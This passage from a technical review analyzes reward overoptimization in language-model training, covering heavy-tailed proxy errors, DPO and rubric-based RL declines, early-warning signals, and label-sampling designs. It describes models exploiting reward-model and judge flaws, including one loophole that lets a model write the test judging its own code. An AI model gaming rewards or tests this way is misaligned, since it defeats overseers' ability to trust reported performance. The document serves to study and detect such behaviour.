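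A bias that is the same for every M would only shift the fitted line up. The bias would change the slope if it varied with M, for example because poorly trained proxies had flatter curves, with more values of n near the maximum. Choosing n on half of the prompts and measuring the gain on the other half would remove the bias but make the estimates noisier.

### When errors have heavy tails

Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is a normally distributed gold reward plus independent normal noise, expected gold reward always rises with proxy reward. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, expected gold reward rises by half a unit for each unit of proxy reward.

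*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result can be very different when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The proxy reward is then heavy-tailed too, so a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Suppose, for example, that an answer from the reference policy has a proxy reward above t with probability t⁻³. A proxy reward above 10,000 then has probability 10⁻¹². Consider a policy that produces such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward is about 15 higher, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, which is not a heavy tail, the same change would produce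 a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

A KL budget would allow this policy even though 99.9% of its answers are no better than before. A very small budget still limits the damage. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can change its average by at most 0.1. But this bound reaches 1, the reward's full range, at 2 nats, so it gives no protection at the divergences where reward curves usually peak.

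Heavy-tailed error can also produce an inverted U when it is independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider selecting only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Under some further conditions, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises, because nearly all of the highest scores are due to error. Unlike the curves from Gao and colleagues' formulas, this one approaches its starting level without falling below it.

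If the errors are independent of true reward and have light tails, true reward can instead grow without limit. Independence is essential, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, true reward V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. As the selection threshold rises, the average V of selected answers peaks at about 0.74, falls to about 0.32 and then slowly rises towards 1. Kwa and colleagues state that it tends to 0, but it tends to 1 because, among answers with V between −1 and 1, those near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. The example still supports their main point, since true reward no longer grows without limit.

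The scores of real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with one of those reward models. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. Such samples reveal little about answers rarer than one in 30,000, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences. A policy that produced the best sequence from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, but they found nothing like the low-divergence exploit in the example above. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depend on true reward.

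One remedy is to cap the reward or compress its extreme values. Another is to replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the log of the average probability ratio π/π_ref under the optimized policy. The policy in the example multiplies the probability of its extreme answers by 10⁹, so its Rényi divergence is about log(10⁶), or 13.8, compared with a KL divergence of 0.02. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the increase in average proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails. This doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward.

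They also show that best-of-n limits proxy reward. It can multiply the probability of an answer by at most n, so with n = 1,000, an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹² still appears less than once in a billion times.

The paper's experiments used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Raising the size of each proxy reward to a power of up to 10 made the tails artificially heavy. With a KL penalty, gold reward no longer rose consistently with proxy reward, while higher-order Rényi penalties gave a steadier relationship. The transformation preserves the ranking of answers, so it would not have affected best-of-n. The paper presents these runs as stress tests because ordinary reward models looked light-tailed there too.

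"Heavy tail" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) rescales proxy reward to between 0 and 1, then calls a tail heavy if many answers score close to 1.

### Curves for direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It increases log(π/π_ref) for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This log ratio, multiplied by a coefficient β, acts as an implicit reward. A smaller β allows a larger KL divergence.

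Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) also found inverted U's in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each method. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the data set. As KL divergence increased, this win rate generally rose and then fell. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

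Each combination of method, size and β is a separate training run, which is an advantage over evaluating one long run. The individual measurements are less precise, since a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points with 256 prompts. The general pattern across runs is therefore more convincing than the exact location of any peak.

Many of the declines came early. With small values of β, the models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Evaluating only the final model of each run would have missed these peaks. A length penalty changed the curves but didn't prevent the decline, so longer summaries can't be the whole explanation.

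Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as their formula. The data therefore don't determine whether the gain would fall to zero at 4 or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO goes wrong because its data don't fully determine the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison that favors the first over the second and one that favors the second over the first. With a uniform reference policy, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. The loss is the same whether they each have a probability of 50% or almost zero, with the third answer taking the rest. Training can therefore shift probability toward answers that nobody has compared.

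Developers also lack a reliable proxy curve for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship, within each model size, between win rate and how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a lower DPO loss does not necessarily mean a higher win rate, even when the training pairs come from the current model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats humped curves as common for these methods. It proposes adjusting β for each pair and using a higher β where the model is unsure which answer is preferred.

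*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo et al., 2026) found the same separation on a data set of helpful and harmless answers. As KL divergence grew, DPO kept improving at predicting preferences in unseen pairs, while its win rate against the reference policy peaked and then declined. In the runs used to compare training costs, however, DPO peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%. With 1,000 answers, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so that fall could easily be noise. *Ultra-DPO* also reports training a model with GRPO against a learned reward model, and there the win rate rose with the learned reward throughout the range evaluated.

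## Falling true performance during reinforcement learning

### Steps, KL divergence and proxy reward

Developers usually track a reinforcement learning run by its training steps, because they can set the number of steps directly and need to know which saved model to keep. But the amount of training in each step varies between studies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used roughly 2,000 answers per step, while *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a legal model with 32 answers per step. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's parameters, also varies.

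KL divergence takes some of these differences into account, but studies report it in different units. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports an average per token (a word fragment that the model generates), whereas the figures in the previous section are for whole answers. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token answer.

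Mistaking divergence per token for divergence per answer can make a model look much closer to its starting point than it is. Sahoo and Shenk report a divergence of 0.00093 nats at step 15 and 0.00725 at step 45, while accuracy fell by 17 points. If these figures were for whole answers, the true accuracy at the two steps could differ by at most 8 points. They are therefore probably averages per token, in which case 0.00725 would amount to about 1 nat for a 140-token answer.

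Proxy reward is useful for comparing fast and slow runs, but it becomes uninformative near its maximum. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the reward on training prompts averaged 98% over steps 400 to 600. At that stage, gold reward can keep falling while proxy reward barely changes. KL divergence and proxy reward can also decrease during training, which makes a curve of gold reward plotted against either one double back.

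### Declines in rubric-based training

Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, and evaluated the science models on 368 research questions that did not appear in training. The 8-billion-parameter science model's gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell by 21.5 points to about 46% at step 600. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, as assumed earlier for the medical task, that fall is almost ten standard errors. But late in training, every answer from this model reached the length limit, so truncation may explain part of the fall.

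The proposed remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. The same remaining criteria apply to all answers to a prompt, which keeps their scores comparable. The table gives gold scores in percent, and "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Task and model size | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
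|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

All six models trained without dropout scored lower late in training than at their peaks. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall, because each peak is the highest of 30 noisy scores. If the true curve were flat and the scores had independent errors of 0.95 points, the highest of 30 would be about 2 points above the average. That could explain much of the 3-point fall in the largest medical model, but not the falls of 16 to 22 points on the science task.

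Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On the science task, the largest model fell 18.0 points from its peak with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. Both runs peaked near step 200, as did the run without dropout. Stopping near step 200 would have helped much more than dropout did. The step-200 model trained without dropout scored 67.5%, about 10 points above either dropout run's average late in training.

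*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead varies the quality of the judge that supplies the reward. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model four times, once for each combination of rubrics (medical or science) and judge (weak or strong). The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Yang and colleagues also used, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the majority of the three-model panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92% of both.

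Every 50 steps, the team tested the medical models on 1,000 questions from HealthBench. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain over the starting model. With the strong judge, it rose to 31.9% at step 350 and stayed near that level.

On its own, the 1.5-point fall is weak evidence of a decline. With a standard deviation of 30 points per question, the fall is 1.1 standard errors if the two scores on each question are independent, and about two if their correlation is 0.7.

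The pattern is clearer in the panel's verdicts on individual criteria. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were no more resistant to the weak judge's errors. Their share on medical questions also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

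A better judge therefore seems to delay or remove the turning point. The runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, too few to tell which.

### Why one run is not enough

Saved models from one run resemble each other, so their scores are not independent. If a run's deviations from a typical run's scores have a correlation of 0.5 between any two evaluations, the 11 evaluations between steps 400 and 600 provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Measuring how much the results vary by chance requires repeating the whole run with different random seeds, which determine things such as the order of the prompts and the answers that the model samples.

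Few teams have the resources to repeat every training run. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses one seed per setting, so its confidence intervals reflect variation among test prompts, not among runs. Yang and colleagues repeated a setting only for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and the results varied enough to change the conclusions.

With 50% dropout, the late gold score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% in the single run without dropout. The score with dropout was therefore 3.0 points higher in one run and 0.1 points lower in the other. The table above, like the paper's main comparison, uses the better run. Yang and colleagues also tested block dropout, which removes similar criteria together and scored 25.1% and 25.9%. They compared the later run of each kind, where block dropout scored 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout.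 In the earlier runs, it scored 1.1 points lower. In both comparisons, the choice of run favors the proposed method. Averaging the repeated runs reduces the gains to about 1.5 points for ordinary dropout over none and 0.9 points for block dropout over ordinary dropout.

These two pairs of runs suggest a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between runs, though four runs give only a rough estimate. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of about 2.3 points. None of the medical gains from dropout reaches 1.5 standard errors, while the gains for the largest science model are about three standard errors. A team would need about five runs of each kind to reduce the standard error to 1 point, which would help distinguish a 2-point gain from noise.

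The six combinations of task and model size provide some replication. In five of them, the run without dropout had the lowest late score of the three runs. If dropout had no effect, the probability of this happening in at least five of the six would be about 2%. Using the other dropout run for the 4-billion-parameter medical model lowers the count to four and raises the probability to 10%. The evidence for a decline without dropout is stronger, because all six runs without dropout declined, three of them by a very large amount.

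### Three points on a falling curve

Sahoo and Shenk's experiment illustrates how little a few measurements can reveal about a turning point. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward depended on legal citations, legal jargon and length, but not on whether the answer was correct. They measured accuracy on 84 questions three times during the first tenth of a 476-step run. The intervals below are approximate and treat the questions as independent.

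| Step | Correct answers out of 84 | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 50.0% | 39–61% |
| 30 | 37 | 44.0% | 33–55% |
| 45 | 28 | 33.3% | 23–43% |

If the measurements are independent, the drop from step 15 to step 30 is 0.8 standard errors, the next drop is 1.4, and the whole fall of 14 correct answers is 2.2. But the model answered the same 84 questions each time, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction. The whole fall is 3.7 standard errors if 14 answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, but 1.7 if 42 went from right to wrong and 28 went the other way.

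Sahoo and Shenk compare this pattern with Gao and colleagues' curve, but accuracy only falls across their three measurements. It could have peaked before step 15, shortly after it, or not at all, since training on a reward that doesn't depend on correctness wouldn't be expected to raise accuracy. To find out, they would have needed to measure the starting model's accuracy on the same questions and take several measurements in the first 15 steps, using many more than 84 questions.

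Accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions fell from 50.0% before training to 7.2% afterward, mainly because the model stopped giving answers in the required format. The share of responses with a proper answer line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The instructions put that line at the end, and training made responses grow until they filled the 256-token limit, which often cut the answer off. Of the roughly 35 responses that did include an answer, 65.7% were correct (confidence interval 49% to 79%). The falling accuracy may therefore show when responses became too long, not when the model's legal reasoning got worse. Testing the trained model with a higher token limit would help separate these two explanations.

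### Signs that might warn of a decline

A warning sign is most useful if it changes while gold reward is still rising. One that changes only when gold reward falls can still be useful if it is easier to measure than gold reward.

The rolling correlation between proxy and gold reward has a good theoretical basis. For the tilted policy, the rate at which expected gold reward changes with λ equals the covariance between proxy and gold reward across the current model's answers to a prompt. Averaged over prompts, this covariance is positive before the turning point and zero at it. A correlation that steadily shrinks toward zero could therefore be an early sign that gold reward is nearing its peak, at least when training stays close to the tilted policy.

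The correlation is hard to measure near the turning point, where it matters most, because it is close to zero there. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.05 from zero by two standard errors takes about 1,600 independent gold labels. Sahoo and Shenk calculated the correlation over windows of 128 answers, which gives a standard error of at least 0.09. Their measured correlation stayed near zero throughout training and ended at −0.02. It did not drop before accuracy fell, so it gave no advance warning.

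The gold score used for the correlation was also flawed, because it barely changed when accuracy fell sharply. It gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On the 320 questions, the model went from 50.0% right and 40.0% wrong to 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the average score fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03.

Sahoo and Shenk's other measure, the Regret Gap, is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in this gold score, with both on a common scale. They set the scale by assuming that proxy reward and the gold score move together during the first 10% of training. All three accuracy measurements in the table come from that period, when accuracy was apparently already falling.

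Huang and colleagues studied the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. For 100 prompts, they sorted answers by hand into eight that exploited flaws in the reward model and eight normal ones. The average similarity between the answers' hidden states was 0.67 among exploits, 0.75 among normal answers and 0.45 between the two groups.

This result shows that hidden states can help tell the two kinds of answer apart once labeled examples are available. Huang and colleagues did not track the similarity alongside gold reward during a run, so they did not show that it precedes or accompanies a decline. They also found that the hidden states for the same answer changed considerably between steps 60 and 240. A detector calibrated early in training could therefore give false alarms later because the model had changed.

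*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has better evidence on timing, for a measure called the self-internalization gap, which can be calculated without a judge. The team put the rubric in the model's instructions, sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and calculated how much less probable these answers were, per token, when the model saw only the prompt. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it.

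Across the four main runs, the panel's score correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with how close the gap was to zero. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap was closest to zero at the same step where the panel's score peaked for the 7-billion-parameter model (step 250) and the 14-billion-parameter model (step 200). For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was closest to zero at step 325, but the panel's score was highest at step 400, the run's last evaluation, so no decline was observed. The gap therefore matched the peak in two runs and may have given a false alarm in the third. Even a measure that peaks at the right step gives no advance warning, because a peak can't be recognized until later values are lower.

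Using the gap to choose a saved model still worked well. It lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score relative to the best possible choice, whereas choosing the model with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. Because even the second loss is small, the panel's score must have fallen very little after its peak, so these runs were not a demanding test.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey other warning signs. They note that a model can exploit a flaw while staying within its KL budget, as in the heavy-tailed example earlier. They also describe work by Miao and colleagues in which the overall size of the numbers in the policy's final layer drops sharply as the policy begins exploiting the reward model. Tracking this "energy loss" takes little computation, but the description suggests that it happens during the exploitation, not before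 it. Wang and colleagues also warn that using such measures to decide when to stop training, or adding them to the training objective, puts the measures under optimization pressure too.

Yang and colleagues report that models trained without dropout produced less varied outputs, but they give only an average over steps 300 to 600. Gold reward had already peaked by then, so the result is not evidence that reduced variety gives early warning of the decline.

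### When the gold measure is wrong

All of these comparisons assume that the gold judge does not share the training judge's errors. A developer who used GPT-4o-mini for both roles would have seen no decline in the rubric experiments.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts how well it will withstand optimization. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared its judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts each in medicine and science. On a scale where perfect agreement is 100, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both. Despite this fairly small difference, training with the two judges had very different outcomes.

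The three panel members scored between 79 and 81, no better than GPT-OSS-120B. The panel and the strong training judge could therefore agree closely partly because they make the same errors. The HealthBench results provide additional evidence because physicians wrote those rubrics, although another AI model, GPT-4.1, applied them.

The rubric can also hide a decline. The panel compared the starting medical model with the one trained under the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including things, such as facts or disclaimers, and only 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults.

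However, the comparison without rubrics was not entirely neutral. The judges had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard may be sensible, but it penalizes the style that training had encouraged. The comparison also covered only the starting and final models, so it can't show whether quality rose before it fell.

Testing on a task less similar to the training prompts may reveal a decline sooner. With the weak judge, the 7-billion-parameter medical model peaked at step 200 on HealthBench and at step 250 on prompts like those used in training. It then lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain, while the panel's score on the familiar prompts fell by less than 2%. The 50-step difference is weak evidence, because it equals the spacing of the HealthBench evaluations. Performance on a less similar task may also decline for reasons that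 don't matter to the developer, such as the model losing a skill that its users don't need.

A model's performance may also depend on how a task is described. If a model solved fewer coding problems with one description of their purpose than with another, a gold measure that used only one of the descriptions would miss the gap. Even a gap that grew during training would not establish a turning point, because both scores could still be rising. Showing a turning point would require scores on the same kind of task from several stages of training, with a later score clearly below an earlier one.

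## Sampling designs that show the turning point early

A developer who trains far past the turning point and labels every saved model will find it, but only after the damage and at great expense. A better design finds it early, which here means before gold reward has lost 5% of its peak gain. On the best-of-n curve R = d(1 − 0.2d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain peaks at 6.25 nats (about 1,400 answers per prompt) and has fallen 5% by 9.4 nats (about 31,500 answers). Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, the gain has fallen 5% when d is a third larger than at the peak. If KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, a run that peaks at step 240 reaches that point at step 320.

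Comparing average gold rewards is a slow way to meet that deadline. On this curve, a loss of 5% of the peak gain is 0.06. If gold labels have a standard deviation of 1, detecting that loss 80% of the time with a one-sided test at the 5% level takes about 3,200 labels at each of the two points, the peak and the later one. Researchers have tested some of the alternatives one at a time, but the label counts below are calculated, and the protocol at the end is an untested proposal.

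### What it costs to leave out the high doses

Suppose a researcher knows that the curve has the form R = d(a − bd), knows the reference policy's average exactly, and wants to estimate the turning point, a/(2b). Dividing the average gain by d gives a − bd, which is a straight line, so measurements at two doses determine both coefficients. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, small errors e₁ and e₂ in the average gains at d₁ and d₂ shift the estimated turning point by

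2.5 × [(5 − d₁)e₂/d₂ − (5 − d₂)e₁/d₁]/(d₂ − d₁).

As with the optimal designs in toxicology, the researcher should divide the labels in proportion to the sizes of the two multipliers. The best lower dose then has √2 − 1, or 41%, of the higher dose's d, and 17% of its KL divergence. The table gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.25 in d. The last column assumes best-of-n sampling with fresh answers for every label.

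| Highest KL tested (nats) | Lower dose (nats) | Share of labels at lower dose | Gold labels | Answers to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 63% | 2,370 | 130,000 |
| 6.25 (the peak) | 1.07 | 60% | 750 | 420,000 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 55% | 190 | 5.2 million |
| 16 | 2.74 | 42% | 40 | 530 million |

Stopping at 4 nats instead of 10 takes 12 times as many labels, but high doses take far more computing. Going from 4 nats to 6.25 saves one label for every 175 extra answers, which is usually a good trade. Going from 6.25 to 10 saves one label for every 8,600 extra answers, which might make sense if the labels come from medical specialists but probably not if they come from an AI judge.

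A standard error of 0.25 still leaves a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 9 nats, or 150 to 22,000 answers per prompt. The width of this interval matters little, because any choice within it loses at most about 4% of the peak gain.

These figures are large-sample approximations, so the 40 in the last row is rough. More importantly, they are valid only if the fitted model is right. If the true gain were 1 − exp(−d), the earlier example of a curve that never falls, fitting the same model to data from the four designs would still give turning points at 4.1, 5.3, 7.2 and 10.1 nats. Two doses aren't enough to reveal this mistake, but extending the range can reveal it, because the estimated turning point moves further out as the doses approach it. A researcher who has an estimate should therefore collect some labels at a third dose well beyond it.

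### A signal that reaches zero at the turning point

The slope of the gold reward curve can be easier to measure than its height. For one prompt, the tilted policy gives answer y the probability π_ref(y) exp(λr(y))/Z, where r is the proxy reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When λ increases slightly, the log of this probability changes at the rate r(y) − r̄, where r̄ is the policy's current average proxy reward. The average gold reward therefore changes at the rate

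average of g(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

where g is the gold reward of an answer. This is the covariance of gold and proxy reward among the policy's own answers to that prompt, the warning sign mentioned in the previous section. Averaged over prompts, it reaches zero at the turning point and is negative beyond it.

If proxy rewards for each prompt follow a normal distribution and the tilted policy follows the same curve, R = d(1 − 0.2d), the correlation between gold and proxy reward falls with d as (1 − 0.4d)/√2. Distinguishing a correlation r from zero takes about 6.2/r² labels in a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, so a correlation of 0.1 takes about 620 labels.

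| KL (nats) | Correlation | Labels to tell it from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 66 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 310 |
| 6.25 | 0 | – |
| 8 | −0.09 | 720 |
| 10 | −0.19 | 180 |

At 8 nats, about 720 labels would show that the slope is negative, while comparing the average gold reward there with the average at the peak would take more than 50,000. The correlation can also be used to forecast the turning point. Measuring it on the reference policy and at 4 nats, then extending the line to zero, would locate the turning point with a standard error of 0.25 using about 450 labels, compared with 2,370 using averages.

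Real training runs weaken the signal in several ways. One that is easy to avoid is pooling answers to different prompts. If both judges give high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones, the correlation across all answers will be positive even if the higher-scored answer to every prompt is worse. The calculation has to compare answers to the same prompt. Sahoo and Shenk used windows of 128 consecutive answers, eight for each of 16 prompts, so their correlation mixed differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt.

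A bigger limitation is that trained models are not tilted policies. Each training step changes the answers to all prompts at once, and the change depends on how the model generalizes, which the covariance doesn't capture. GRPO also divides proxy rewards by their standard deviation among the answers to a prompt, so the covariance with the rescaled reward matches GRPO training more closely. The covariance also approaches zero when proxy reward stops varying, even if true performance is not near its turning point. Late in Yang and colleagues' medical run, the average training reward was 98% of the maximum, which left little variation to measure.

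The covariance also can't reflect behavior that the current model hasn't shown. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on simulated traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game, using nine flawed proxy rewards. They mostly found clear positive correlations between proxy and true reward, even where larger agents earned less true reward than smaller ones. Each correlation came from only 30 episodes, and some of the variation between episodes probably came from chance events in the simulation rather than the agent's choices, which would have much the same effect as mixing prompts. Even so, a positive correlation doesn't rule out a fall in true reward under further optimization.

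### Where to put the labels

Before a run, the turning point could plausibly be at 1 nat or at 20, so doses should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With KL divergences of 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats, one dose will be within a factor of √2 of any turning point in the range. Under either of Gao and colleagues' formulas, the gain at that dose is less than 4% below the peak gain. Casero-Alonso and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding low doses made hormesis easier to detect, but reward curves need extra doses at the high end.

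For a training run, doubling the KL divergence means multiplying the number of steps by about 1.4. Yang and colleagues evaluated their medical model every 20 steps on 1,000 prompts, which takes 30,000 gold labels over 600 steps. Spacing the evaluations by a factor of 1.4 instead, at steps 75, 106, 150, 212, 300, 424 and 600, would allow more than 4,000 labels at each step from the same 30,000. Saving models costs little, so a developer can save one every 20 steps, label outputs from only a few, and go back to the others once the turning point is roughly known.

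At the prices Yang and colleagues list for the gold judge, 30,000 labels would cost about $400, assuming 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per label. So the number of training runs is a tighter limit than the number of labels when the judge is an AI, but not when the judges are human experts.

In best-of-n, the labels should go mainly to answers with high proxy quantiles. Suppose a researcher has a large pool of reference-policy answers and can collect 1,000 gold labels. They could label answers at random or put 250 labels in each of four bands of proxy quantile: the bottom 90%, the next 9%, the next 0.9% and the top 0.1%. For each design, the table gives the number of labels on actual best-of-n answers that would give the same precision, counting only the variation in gold reward among answers with the same quantile.

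| n | 1,000 random labels | 250 labels in each band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 306 |
| 10 | 190 | 256 |
| 100 | 20 | 268 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 240 |

Labels on randomly chosen samples are nearly useless at n = 1,000, while the banded design works about equally well at every n. The researcher has to weight each label by its band's share of the pool, or the results will be badly biased.

The same pool can approximate a tilted policy if each answer is weighted by exp(λ × proxy reward). Aouad and colleagues tried this with their 8,192 answers per prompt, and the heights of the resulting peaks grew with the amount of preference data in almost the same way as under best-of-n. However, the effective sample size shrinks quickly as the weighting gets stronger. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the weighted pool is equivalent to about 150 equally weighted answers per prompt at 2 nats, but fewer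 than three at 4 nats. No weighting of 8,192 answers can exceed 9 nats. Reweighting therefore takes little compute and is useful for studying the start of the curve, but it can't be used to study answers that the reference policy never gives.

### Cheaper runs that go too far

The proxy reward at the turning point of a best-of-n pilot can serve as a rough warning threshold for a training run, although nobody seems to have tested how well it predicts the turning point in training. A pilot that shows no decline is weaker evidence, because training can amplify an exploit too rare to appear in the pilot's samples.

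A small training run that deliberately continues past the turning point provides the missing falling side of the curve. It should have no KL penalty, because the penalty would act much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, which gives some reason to expect the result to carry over to a larger model. If true performance peaks and then falls in the small run, it probably will in the large one too, but the absence of a fall in the small run doesn't rule one out, because a larger model may find an exploit that the small one couldn't.

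In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) give the best evidence that small runs can forecast large ones. They trained models on programming problems with a loophole, which in one version let the model write the test function that judged its own code. For each training prompt, their simulator stores the probabilities that an answer is correct, exploits the loophole or does neither. At each simulated step, it samples answers from these probabilities instead of running a language model, then adjusts the probabilities by amounts learned from real runs. These adjustments account for how rewarding an exploit on one prompt affects all the others.

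Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used it to forecast the step at which half of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers would become exploits, in each of eight training setups, given only a sample of that model's answers before training. The forecast of the median step was off by 11.3% on average, while five real runs of the same setup gave an error of 23.5%.

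The simulation could beat real runs because runs of the same setup differ a lot, which makes a median of five noisy. Deng and colleagues split ten real runs of each setup in half and used one half to predict the other. Even a forecast equal to the average of all ten would have had roughly half of the 23.5% error, so the simulator did about as well as this test could show. Its advantage nearly vanished for the earliest fifth of the runs, where the average loss was 7.9% against 8.3%.

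This outcome is not the turning point, because correct answers can start to decline long before half of all answers are exploits. The method also needs a detector that already recognizes the exploit. The data set of 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or about 28 per run.

A developer could also train against weaker proxies, whose turning points come sooner, and extrapolate to the proxy it plans to use. Gao and colleagues found that the harm coefficient b changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. If a small proxy has b = 0.4 instead of 0.2, its turning point comes at 1.6 nats instead of 6.25, and a researcher can measure well past it with 32 answers per prompt instead of 60,000. This takes less computing but more labels. The peak gain is half as large, so locating the turning point with the same relative precision takes four times as many labels. The proxy also can't be too weak,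 since reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### A known flaw as a positive control

A monitoring plan that finds no decline may be unable to detect one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a setup that could serve as a positive control. One AI judge scores answers normally, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a planted feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model is trained on the sum, but the researchers also have the first judge's score, so they can see when the model begins to exploit the bonus.

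A 4-billion-parameter model was trained with four kinds of bonus on each of two tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model started exploiting the bonus somewhere between step 68 and step 478, and in the other two it never did. Planting a flaw therefore doesn't guarantee a positive control, so a developer needs to check that the model found it.

The six runs also show how uncertain a starting point can be even when both scores are known. Wang and colleagues defined it using 12 combinations of thresholds, which for one run gave starting points ranging from step 301 to step 443.

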